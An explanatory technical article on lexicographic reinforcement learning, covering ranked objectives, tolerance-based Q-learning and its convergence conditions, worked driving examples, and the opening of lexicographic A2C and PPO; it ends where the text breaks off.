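# Lexicographic policy-gradient, actor-critic and soft Q-decomposition algorithms

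## Learning from objectives in strict order of priority

Lexicographic reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from several rewards that its designer has ranked. The second reward only decides between courses of action that are equally good for the first, the third only between those still tied after the second, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, where a word's second letter matters only among words with the same first letter. A typical use puts safety first and performance second. For example, a car should avoid collisions and, among the ways of driving that avoid them equally well, choose the quickest. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a milder example, in which the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to reach it fast.

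Most lexicographic algorithms are ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms with the ranking built in, so the ordinary ones need a short introduction.

### Learning from one reward

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state.

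The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less. A policy's score is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The Q-function is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

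$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\right], \qquad \mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action beats what the policy does on average in that state.

Value-based methods learn the Q-function and then take the action with the highest value. The best known is Q-learning. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ it moves the old estimate a little, by a learning rate $\alpha$, towards the reward just received plus the best value available next:

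$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Policy-gradient methods skip the detour and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm shifts them in the direction that raises $J$. The usual estimate of that direction, from a batch of $N$ steps, is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

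The policy-gradient update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The true advantage is unknown, so an actor-critic method trains a second function, the critic, to estimate $V$. It then estimates the advantage with the temporal-difference error $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, whose expected value equals the advantage when $V$ is accurate. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is the basic version of this method.

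Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) squeezes several gradient steps out of one batch of experience. Done naively this often produces ruinously large changes of policy, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed, so PPO discourages large changes. One version does it with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

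$$K^{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The 2017 paper has the two policies inside the divergence the other way round.) The other version clips the probability ratio to a narrow band around 1, and it did better in the original tests: on seven simulated robotics tasks Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 for the best clipped setting and 0.74 for the best KL setting. The difference deserves a note because the lexicographic convergence result for PPO concerns the KL version. The two may be closer than they look. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that a KL penalty reproduces the clipped gradient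 exactly, provided its coefficient may vary from sample to sample. A single fixed $\kappa$ remains a different algorithm.

### Several rewards, ranked

A multi-objective MDP is an MDP whose reward is a vector of $m$ numbers, one per objective. Each objective can have its own discount factor. A policy $\pi$ has $m$ expected returns, $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_m(\pi)$, so the best policy is undefined until we specify how to compare vectors of returns.

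Strict priority compares them by elimination. Start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies. Keep those with the highest first return, then among the survivors those with the highest second return, and so on:

$$\Pi_i = \left\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : J_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi')\right\}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Any policy left in $\Pi_m$ is lexicographically optimal. For example, a problem might have two objectives, safety first and task performance second, and only three possible policies.

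| Policy | Safety return | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 9.9 | 100 |

The first round keeps A and B, which tie at 10, and drops C. The second round keeps B. C's task return is twenty times B's, but this doesn't affect the choice because C has already been eliminated.

With a tolerance, the rule forgives a small shortfall $\epsilon_i$ on each objective except the last, which needs none:

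$$\Pi_i^{\epsilon} = \left\{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1}^{\epsilon} : J_i(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}^{\epsilon}} J_i(\pi') - \epsilon_i\right\}$$

With a tolerance of 0.2 on the safety return, any policy that scores at least 9.8 passes. All three policies do, and C is chosen because it does best on the task. The tolerance is always measured from the best safety return, which is B's, so a fourth policy with a safety return of 9.75 would fail. It would be within 0.2 of C but 0.25 short of B. This tolerance applies to the return of a whole policy, whereas Q-learning methods apply one to single actions in single states, where small losses can add up over an episode.

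A learning agent can hardly avoid using some tolerance, because its estimates of equal quantities are almost never equal. If it estimates the safety of A at 10.003 and that of B at 9.998, a rule with zero tolerance picks A, so random error determines the task performance. To pick B, the agent needs a tolerance larger than the estimation error but smaller than 0.1, the true safety gap between B and C. The designer does not know that gap beforehand. Much of the trouble with these algorithms, in theory and in practice, comes from the difficulty of choosing a tolerance between these two limits.

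### Why not a weighted sum?

A simple alternative is to add the two rewards into one, $wJ_1 + J_2$, where $w$ is the weight on safety, and maximize the sum with an ordinary algorithm. B then scores $10w + 5$ and C scores $9.9w + 100$, so B scores higher only if $0.1w > 95$, or $w > 950$.

Calculating that weight requires knowing the returns. If C's safety return were 9.999, the weight would have to exceed 95,000. At that weight, an error of 0.0001 in the estimated safety return has the same effect as 9.5 units of task return, about three times the difference between A and B. If a designer picks a huge weight as a precaution, errors in the estimated safety return therefore obscure differences in the second objective.

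A weight large enough to select the right policy can still rank the others wrongly. At $w = 951$ policy C scores 9,514.9 and the safer A scores only 9,512. At $w = 1{,}000$ A moves ahead of C, 10,002 to 10,000. But a policy that tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between B and C has a safety return of 9.95 and a weighted score of 10,002.5, so it also beats A. However large the weight, mixing a small enough share of C into B gives a policy that outscores A despite being less safe.

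Shakerinava and colleagues trace the failure to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If someone prefers B to A and A to C, continuity requires some gamble between B and C that is exactly as good as A. Under strict priority no such gamble exists, because any chance of C makes the gamble less safe than A, and with no chance of C the gamble is just B. A single number can represent preferences only if they satisfy continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) can be represented by a vector of utilities, compared lexicographically.

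It is less clear how much this matters in practice. An agent that only has to find the best policy doesn't need to rank the worse ones correctly, and Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The case against weights is strongest when the environment is unknown, because no one can tell whether a weight of 951 is large enough.

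### Why not a fixed limit?

A constrained MDP treats safety as a requirement:

$$\max_\pi J_{\mathrm{task}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\mathrm{safety}}(\pi) \ge \theta$$

The threshold $\theta$ is part of the problem statement. If it is 9.5, all three policies qualify and C wins, while if it is 10.5, none qualifies and the problem has no solution. A threshold of exactly 10 gives B, so a constraint can reproduce strict priority, but only if the designer already knows that 10 is the best attainable value. Strict priority doesn't require this knowledge, because the maximum used in the first round of elimination is learned. Skalse and colleagues' main argument for the lexicographic approach is that one may want a policy that is as safe as possible without knowing how safe that is.

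However, where a real requirement exists, such as a legal ceiling on emissions, a constraint is the correct formulation and strict priority is wasteful. B gives up 95 units of task return for 0.1 of safety, which few people would accept if a safety of 9.9 were already enough. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives which cannot be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice.

The two formulations also produce different kinds of policy. With the threshold at 9.95, the best policy is the coin toss between B and C, which has a task return of 52.5; B alone earns 5, and C alone breaks the limit. Constrained problems often need this sort of randomisation. Worse, the right behaviour in one state can depend on where else the agent might have started. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay, which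 earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. The right state gives +1 on both. Only immediate rewards count, and the constrained return must average at least zero, so positive returns from starts on the right can offset violations on the left. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best stationary policy stays there a third of the time; if it starts there with probability 0.75, the best policy stays two thirds of the time.

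In that example, giving the constrained reward strict priority leads to a simpler optimal policy, which is to always stay. More generally, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite lexicographic MDP with discount factors below 1 has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, just as with a single reward.

That property holds only when the tolerance is zero. With two objectives and a tolerance on the whole policy's return, the second round of elimination is a constrained MDP whose threshold is the best attainable safety minus the tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 brings back the coin toss. The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO also borrow the Lagrange multiplier from constrained optimisation, a learned weight that rises while the policy violates a constraint.

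### The algorithm of 1998

Lexicographic reinforcement learning began with *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998). Its running example is Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. The ass wants to eat, but it also wants to keep thieves from the plate it is not eating from, so it never moves and starves. The paper proposes ranking the two aims, with eating enough to survive first and losing as few dishes as possible second.

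Gábor and colleagues saw that a second criterion is useful only if the first leaves ties, so they created ties by capping the first return at a critical level. In the A/B/C example, a cap of 9.5 on safety makes all three policies tie, and the method selects C, as the constraint did. With a cap of 10.5, which no policy reaches, A and B tie for first on safety and the method selects B, whereas the constrained problem has no solution at that threshold.

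Their Q-learning rule keeps one Q-function per criterion. The first follows the ordinary update. The second may look ahead only to actions that the first already rates as best:

$$Q_2(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_2(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_2 + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_1(s')} Q_2(s',a')\right), \qquad A_1(s') = \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')$$

Without the restriction to $A_1(s')$, the second Q-function would be based on future actions that the agent's first criterion rules out.

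They argued for convergence one component at a time. The first Q-function converges as usual. They claimed that the set $A_1$ eventually stops changing because there are finitely many actions, and that the second Q-function is from then on learning an ordinary problem with fewer actions. The claim about $A_1$ is weak because two actions with equal true values can have unequal estimates at every finite step, so the set of exact maximisers may never stop changing. The second criterion was meant to decide between just such actions. Skalse and colleagues note that the 1998 algorithm is theirs with the tolerance set to zero. They list a convergence proof among their additions, and it requires a tolerance above zero.

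The small 1998 experiment used tic-tac-toe, with the result of the game as the first criterion and its length as the second. The learners used adaptive real-time dynamic programming, a model-based relative of Q-learning. Against opponents ranging from perfect to fully random, the learner with two criteria avoided defeat in 85 to 100 per cent of the reachable final positions, compared with 73 to 76 per cent for the learner with one criterion. Gábor and colleagues attributed the difference to exploration rather than to the ranking itself, because the second criterion made untried moves look attractive. When they gave the one-criterion learner a standard exploration strategy, it did about as well as the two-criterion learner.

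### What a convergence proof can promise

Later algorithms come with stronger arguments, though "converges" covers several quite different promises.

An asymptotic result guarantees that the policy approaches the desired one as the number of steps goes to infinity, but it guarantees nothing about the policy after a million steps. A finite-time result guarantees that, after a given number of samples, the shortfall is below a stated bound with at least a stated probability. With ranked objectives, each objective has its own shortfall, and these shortfalls interact. If estimates of the safety return can be off by 0.06, B may appear as 9.94 and C as 9.96, and the agent will settle on the wrong policy with full confidence in its task return. The tie between A and B is even harder to handle, because no finite amount of noisy data can establish that two returns are exactly equal. A finite-time guarantee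 for strict priority therefore needs either a tolerance or an assumption about how far apart unequal returns must be.

Proofs also differ in whether they guarantee a global or a local optimum. A globally optimal policy is at least as good as every other policy, while a locally optimal one is only at least as good as those with nearby parameter settings. Local optima cause more trouble than usual when objectives are ranked. Suppose gradient ascent on safety gets stuck at a return of 8 because no small change improves it. The second stage then looks for the best task performance among nearby policies that keep safety at about 8, as if the first objective had been fully met. Skalse and colleagues claim a local optimum for their version of A2C and a global one for their version of PPO, each up to an error that depends on how much the networks can represent.

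A tabular agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, so correcting one leaves the rest unchanged. With function approximation, usually a neural network, each correction also shifts the estimates for other states. Tabular proofs do not carry over to function approximation, which large problems require because they have too many states for a table. Skalse and colleagues prove that their Q-learning method converges for finite sets of states and actions, but their safety experiments use a neural network version.

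These guarantees do not cover behaviour during training. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms learn a policy that is safe in the limit, but do not guarantee safety along the way. Their Q-learning theorem requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. The agent in the example starts without the table of returns, so it learns that C is less safe than B by running C. This is harmless in a simulator, but a car learning on public roads would have collisions before it learned a safe policy.

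## Lexicographic Q-learning with a tolerance

The 1998 algorithm used the second objective only when two actions had exactly equal values for the first, and learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. Skalse and colleagues instead keep an action as a candidate if its estimated value is within a tolerance $\tau > 0$ of the best. This tolerance applies to a single action in a single state, so the agent can use it again at every step.

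### The algorithm

The agent keeps one table of Q-values per reward, $Q_1, \dots, Q_m$, each with an entry for every state and action. In each state $s$ it starts from the full set of actions, $A_0(s) = A$, and filters it once per objective, in order of priority:

$$A_i(s) = \left\{a \in A_{i-1}(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\right\}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

At least one action always survives, because the best of the remaining actions passes its own test.

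The agent chooses actions by lexicographic $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. With a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks at random from all the actions, and otherwise at random from the final set $A_m(s)$. The theory requires $\epsilon$ to fall to zero, but so slowly that its sum over time is infinite. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state satisfies both requirements. Over a million visits, this gives about 14 random choices on average, or three to four per action if there are four actions. With $\epsilon = 1/n^2$ the sum is finite, so the agent eventually stops exploring and might never retry an action that it underrated early on.

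After each step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates every table:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

The maximum for the first objective ranges over all actions, so $Q_1$ follows ordinary Q-learning. For each later objective, it ranges only over the actions that remain after filtering by the earlier objectives, as in the 1998 rule.

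### One state by hand

Suppose a car has come up behind a slow lorry. Its first objective is safety, its second is progress, and its tables contain these values:

| Action | $Q_1$ (safety) | $Q_2$ (progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop back | 10.00 | 1 |
| Follow | 9.97 | 4 |
| Overtake | 9.95 | 6 |
| Use the hard shoulder | 8.00 | 9 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, an action needs a safety value of at least 9.90, which excludes the hard shoulder and leaves the other three actions. The best progress value among those three is 6, so an action also needs a progress value of at least 5.9, and only overtaking meets that threshold. If $\epsilon$ is 0.08, the car overtakes with probability 0.94 and takes each of the other actions, including the hard shoulder, with probability 0.02.

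With $\tau = 0.04$ the car instead follows the lorry, with $\tau = 0.01$ it drops back, and with $\tau = 2$ it takes the hard shoulder. The right tolerance depends on the true values, which the agent doesn't have. If dropping back, following and overtaking are equally safe and the differences between their safety values in the table are noise, overtaking is the correct choice. If the table is accurate, overtaking gives up 0.05 of safety for progress, which strict priority forbids.

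Now suppose the car got here by changing lanes one step earlier, and that this step earned 0 for safety and 1 for progress. The old estimates for the lane change were 9 and 3, the learning rate is 0.1 and both discount factors are 0.99. The new estimates are

$$Q_1: \; 0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.99 \times 10) = 9.09$$

$$Q_2: \; 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (1 + 0.99 \times 6) = 3.394$$

An ordinary Q-learner for progress would have used the hard shoulder's value of 9 instead of overtaking's 6, giving an updated value of 3.691. The first update, to $Q_1$, takes no account of the tolerance. It uses 10.00, the value of dropping back, although the car is about to overtake, which is worth only 9.95.

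Skalse and colleagues allow three other update rules. SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next, so if the car overtakes, the safety update uses 9.95. Expected SARSA uses the average over the agent's current action probabilities, including exploration, which is about 9.91 here. Double Q-learning addresses the tendency of the maximum of several noisy estimates to be too high. For example, if three actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.085 on average. To reduce this bias, Double Q-learning keeps two tables per reward, picks the best surviving action from one and reads its value from the other.

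### The convergence theorem

By Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in any multi-objective MDP, whether it uses lexicographic Q-learning, SARSA or Expected SARSA, if five conditions hold:

1. The sets of states and actions are finite.
2. All reward functions are bounded.
3. Either every discount factor is below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability one.
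4. The learning rates lie between 0 and 1. For each pair of state and action, the rates $\alpha_t(s,a)$ have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum, both with probability one.
5. The tolerance satisfies $0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \ne a'} |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a')|$, where $q_i$ is the true Q-function for objective $i$.

Theorem 2 extends the result to lexicographic Double Q-learning under the same five conditions. The theorem holds for any way of choosing actions that converges to the actions in $A_m(s)$, such as lexicographic $\epsilon$-greedy.

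The first four conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning with a single reward. In condition 4, the first sum must be infinite so that the agent can recover from any bad starting estimate, which requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Keeping the second sum finite makes the noise die out. A learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th update meets both requirements, while a constant rate of 0.1 fails the second. Neither theorem covers LDQN, which uses neural networks instead of tables.

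Thresholded versions of lexicographic Q-learning, which cap an objective at a level fixed in advance, have weaker theoretical support. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the earlier proposals for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which Q-learning relies on, does not apply to them.

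### Condition 5 rules out ties

Taken literally, condition 5 limits the theorem to problems in which a learner using only the first reward would do equally well. The tolerance must be positive and smaller than the gap between any two actions' values, for every objective and in every state, which is possible only if no two actions ever tie. Without ties on the first objective, exactly one action passes the first filter in each state. The optimal policy for the first reward is then the only lexicographically optimal policy, and the other rewards never influence a decision.

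Terminal states cause a second difficulty. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one where every action leads back to the same state with a reward of zero. All actions there have a value of zero, so if the state has at least two actions, the smallest gap is zero and no tolerance qualifies. The second option in condition 3, which requires every policy to reach a terminal state, therefore contradicts condition 5. Leaving terminal states out of the minimum fixes this, since the agent has nothing to choose in them.

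Fixing the first difficulty requires looking at the proof, which is by induction over the objectives. $Q_1$ follows ordinary Q-learning, so it converges to its true values under conditions 1 to 4. Assume the tables for all objectives above the $i$th have converged, and consider one of the filters that use them. Suppose every estimate is within $e$ of its true value, and let $g$ be the gap between the best true value in the current set and the next lower one.

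- An action that truly ties for best has an estimate at most $2e$ below the highest estimate, so it survives if $2e \le \tau$.
- An action that is truly worse has an estimate at least $g - 2e$ below the highest, so it drops out if $2e < g - \tau$.

If $\tau$ lies strictly between 0 and $g$, convergence guarantees that the errors eventually become small enough for both inequalities to hold. From then on, the filter's output stays the same. With $\tau = 0$, the first inequality would require perfect estimates, which is the gap in the argument of Gábor and colleagues.

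Once the filters for the higher-priority objectives stop changing, learning $Q_i$ is ordinary Q-learning on an MDP with fewer actions in each state. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, had already used the same filter for planning, where the agent knows the transition probabilities. They proved that each sweep of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, provided the objectives above have converged. Learning from samples adds noise, which the decreasing learning rate averages out. The values $Q_i$ reached before the filters settled act only as a starting point, and the infinite sum in condition 4 removes their effect. So $Q_i$ also converges, and the induction continues with the next objective.

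The argument requires only that $\tau$ be smaller than the smallest *nonzero* gap between the best surviving action and a worse one, so the values need not all differ. Suppose four actions have true safety values of 10, 10, 9.9 and 9.899. No tolerance satisfies condition 5 as printed, because the first two actions tie. The proof works with any tolerance below 0.1, and the difference of 0.001 between the two losing actions is irrelevant. With this weaker condition, the theorem covers the problems the algorithm is meant for, at least for Q-learning. Condition 5 has the same form in the conference paper and the December 2022 preprint, and nobody appears to have published a correction or a reply.

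### SARSA needs more than Q-learning

Condition 5 does not specify which policy the true values $q_i$ belong to. This makes no difference to Q-learning, whose first table converges to the values of the best policy regardless of how the agent acts while learning. It matters for SARSA, which learns the values of the policy the agent is currently following, because a tolerance can make a bad policy look acceptable when its actions are judged by that policy's own values.

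Suppose an agent is guarding a store. On the first objective, each step on guard gives a reward of 0.2 and returns the agent to the same state, while leaving gives 10 and ends the episode. On the second objective, each step on guard gives −1 and leaving gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, guarding forever is worth $0.2/0.01 = 20$ on the first objective, so the lexicographically optimal policy is to stay. Under that policy, the values of the two actions differ by 10 on the first objective and by 100 on the second. A tolerance of 0.5 therefore easily satisfies condition 5 (ignoring the terminal state), and Q-learning correctly eliminates leaving.

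SARSA can settle on the wrong policy. If the agent's current policy is to leave, the first table contains 10 for leaving and $0.2 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.1$ for staying one more step. These values are within 0.5 of each other, so both actions are kept, and the agent leaves because leaving is better on the second objective. The updated tables keep leading to the same choice, so the agent collects half of the attainable first return. Preventing this requires a tolerance below 0.1, the gap under the *leaving* policy. For SARSA and Expected SARSA, the tolerance must therefore also be smaller than the gaps under any policy on which the agent might get stuck.

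### Nobody knows the gap in advance

Even the weaker condition is hard to use. Skalse and colleagues call condition 5 "quite strong" and acknowledge that one cannot in general determine the upper limit on $\tau$ beforehand. The limit is the smallest relevant gap over all states and objectives, so a single state with a narrow gap lowers it for the whole problem.

In safety problems, the gap in value between a safe action and a risky one is likely to be small. An action with a one in ten thousand chance of a crash that costs 100 is only 0.01 worse than a safe action. If the crash is certain but 1,000 steps away, the difference is 0.004 at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1 treats both cases as ties and chooses between the actions by progress. A lower tolerance would require more accurate estimates. A tolerance of half the gap leaves the most room for error, and even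 then every relevant estimate must be within a quarter of the gap of its true value. For the one in ten thousand crash, that means an accuracy of 0.0025. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and Yang, 2025) lists heuristic threshold tuning among the weaknesses of existing lexicographic methods.

One remedy is to shrink the tolerance towards zero during training, so that it eventually falls below the gap, whatever the gap is. Skalse and colleagues consider varying tolerances in their supplementary material and point out that a tolerance that shrinks too fast can fail. This is because the first inequality in the proof, $2e \le \tau$, requires the errors to stay below half the tolerance, so they must shrink faster than the tolerance does.

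For example, suppose the agent has tried each of two equally safe actions $n = 10{,}000$ times, and the outcomes of each have a standard deviation of 1. The two averages typically differ by about 0.014. If the tolerance is $1/n$, or 0.0001, the agent recognises the tie only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and otherwise its choice depends on random error, as in the 1998 algorithm. If the tolerance is $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.1, the agent recognises the tie almost every time, but until the tolerance shrinks further, it also treats any true gap of less than about 0.1 as a tie.

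Errors in Q-learning can shrink far more slowly than those of simple averages, because each estimate is built on other estimates. With one state, one action, a fixed reward and a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of $1/n$ leaves about 87 per cent of the initial error after a million updates, while a rate of $n^{-0.6}$ leaves only about 0.2 per cent. Both rates meet condition 4. If two tied actions lead to different states, there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, so how fast the tolerance can safely shrink depends on the learning rate and the discount factor as well as on the noise. Theorem 1 doesn't help in choosing that speed, since it concerns only the limit. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* later provided guarantees for finite amounts of experience, in the form of regret bounds.

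### What a tolerance can cost

Skalse and colleagues expect the algorithm to behave well as long as $\tau$ is small, and they support this with a result that drops condition 5. Proposition 1 concerns any positive tolerance and assumes only conditions 1 to 4. If $\pi^*$ is a lexicographically optimal policy and $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy at time $t$, then, up to an error that vanishes as $t$ grows,

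$$J_1(\pi^*) - J_1(\pi_t) \le \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_2(\pi^*) - J_2(\pi_t) \le \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

The first bound follows from adding up the losses. In each state the agent picks an action whose first value is at most $\tau$ below the best, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. But it does the same in the next state, and in the one after that. Discounting shrinks the later losses, so the total is at most

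$$\tau + \gamma\tau + \gamma^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the permitted loss is 10. If the discount factor is 1, which condition 3 allows for tasks that always end, this bound is infinite, but the loss in total reward is still at most $\tau$ times the expected number of steps.

An agent can lose much more than the tolerance, because the tolerance applies at every step. Suppose a car on an endless road can drive carefully, which earns 1 for safety per step, or quickly, which earns 0.901 for safety and more for progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, always driving carefully is worth 100 in safety. Driving quickly for one step and carefully ever after is worth 99.901, which is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the agent drives quickly to make more progress. It makes the same choice at every step, so its actual safety return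 is 90.1. The best safety value in $Q_1$ is still 100, because $Q_1$ ignores the tolerance. The learned policy's safety return therefore has to be measured separately.

In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues set the tolerance to between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the best Q-value. At a discount factor of 0.99, even a tolerance of 1 per cent permits the loss of the entire return. On the endless road, the tolerance would be 1, so the car could choose an action that earns nothing for safety, because doing so for a single step is worth 99, which is just within the tolerance. A percentage is too strict where the best value is zero, as it is for a penalty that the agent can avoid altogether, because the tolerance is then also zero and the agent follows the 1998 rule again. The experiments further departed from the theorem's conditions by using a constant exploration rate and, in the tabular runs,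 a constant learning rate.

The second bound in Proposition 1 may look surprising, since the first filter can make mistakes that affect the second objective. For Q-learning these mistakes are harmless. Once the estimates are good enough, every action that truly ties for best on the first objective survives the first filter, possibly along with some that are slightly worse. The second objective therefore has at least as many actions to choose from as strict priority would give it, and only its own tolerance can cost it anything. (A tolerance exactly equal to some true gap is an exception, because noise could then keep moving an action in and out of the set.)

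The argument fails for SARSA, which Proposition 1 also covers. Suppose the car comes to a fork. On the left road it can drive carefully, earning 1 for safety and 0.5 for progress per step, or quickly, earning 0.901 and 0.7. On the right road it can only drive carefully, earning 1 for safety and 0 for progress. The lexicographically optimal policy is to go left and drive carefully, which is worth 100 in safety and 50 in progress, counted from the first step on the road. With a tolerance of 0.1, the car always drives quickly on the left road, so SARSA gives that road a safety value of 90.1 and the right road one of 100. The car therefore goes right and loses 50 on the second objective, five times what Proposition 1 permits. (The car has to return to the fork occasionally to learn these values, which changes the figures only slightly.) SARSA does satisfy the first bound, because a policy that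 always chooses actions within $\tau$ of the best by its own values is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ short of the optimum.

### Why nothing follows for a third objective

Proposition 1 stops at the second objective for good reason. Consider a single decision between two actions, with three objectives and a tolerance of 0.1:

| Action | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | 100 |
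| Y | 9.95 | 6 | 0 |

Strict priority picks X, which is better on the first objective, and gets 100 on the third. With the tolerance, both actions pass the first filter. Y then beats X on the second objective by more than 0.1, so X is eliminated and the third return is 0. Both bounds hold, since the agent loses 0.05 on the first objective and gains 1 on the second. But X's third value could be arbitrarily large, so no bound on the third objective's loss can depend only on $\tau$ and $\gamma$. A looser first filter lets more actions through, and one of them can beat the action that is best for the third objective on the second objective, eliminating it. Skalse and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to problems with two rewards, or to users who mainly care about the top two.

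### Per-action tolerances and total budgets

A designer is more likely to have in mind a total loss on an objective than a loss per action. Wray and colleagues had such users in mind, for example the driver of a semi-autonomous car who, if not tired, would accept a slightly longer journey in exchange for less manual driving. To keep the total loss below a budget $\delta$, they set the per-action tolerance to $(1-\gamma)\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 0.1 gives a tolerance of 0.001. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can use a tolerance this small, but a learning agent would need estimates accurate to within 0.0005 to be sure of recognising a tie.

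Such a small tolerance also excludes actions that the budget allows. Suppose the budget is 1, so the tolerance is 0.01, and a shortcut at the start of the journey saves a great deal of time but reduces safety by 0.5, once. The shortcut fits within the budget, but the filter removes it because 0.5 is more than 0.01. This happens because the rule divides the budget evenly over all steps. The agent's loss on the second objective can be arbitrarily large, since there is no limit to how much time the shortcut might save.

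Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, make the same criticism of per-action tolerances. In their example, one route to a goal costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and another costs 1 and 0. With a budget of 0.3 on the first objective, the best policy is random, like the earlier coin toss between B and C. It takes the second route with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected second cost to 0.7. A per-action filter with a tolerance of 0.3 removes the second route and leaves the cost at 1. Miura and colleagues instead solve a series of constrained problems, one per objective, in which each budget applies to the whole policy. Their method finds the optimum, but it is a planning method and requires known transition probabilities.

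## Lexicographic A2C and PPO

Policy-gradient methods adjust the whole policy instead of filtering actions in each state, so a tolerance on the policy's return suits them better than one on single actions. LA2C and LPPO, the lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO by Skalse and colleagues, turn the ranking into a series of constrained problems, as the planner of Miura and colleagues does. Unlike the planner, they need no transition probabilities and work on all the problems at once.

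### One constrained problem per objective

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $K_i(\theta)$ the function that the algorithm tries to raise for objective $i$. For now, $K_i$ can stand for the expected return $J_i$. Suppose that training has already found parameters $\theta'$ that are lexicographically optimal for objectives 1 to $i-1$, and let $k_j = K_j(\theta')$ be the values it attained. The problem for objective $i$ is then

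$$\max_\theta K_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_j(\theta) \ge k_j - \tau \quad \text{for all } j < i$$

The tolerance $\tau$ applies to the whole policy's return. It must be positive because the solution method requires a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The old parameters $\theta'$ give such a policy, with a margin of exactly $\tau$.

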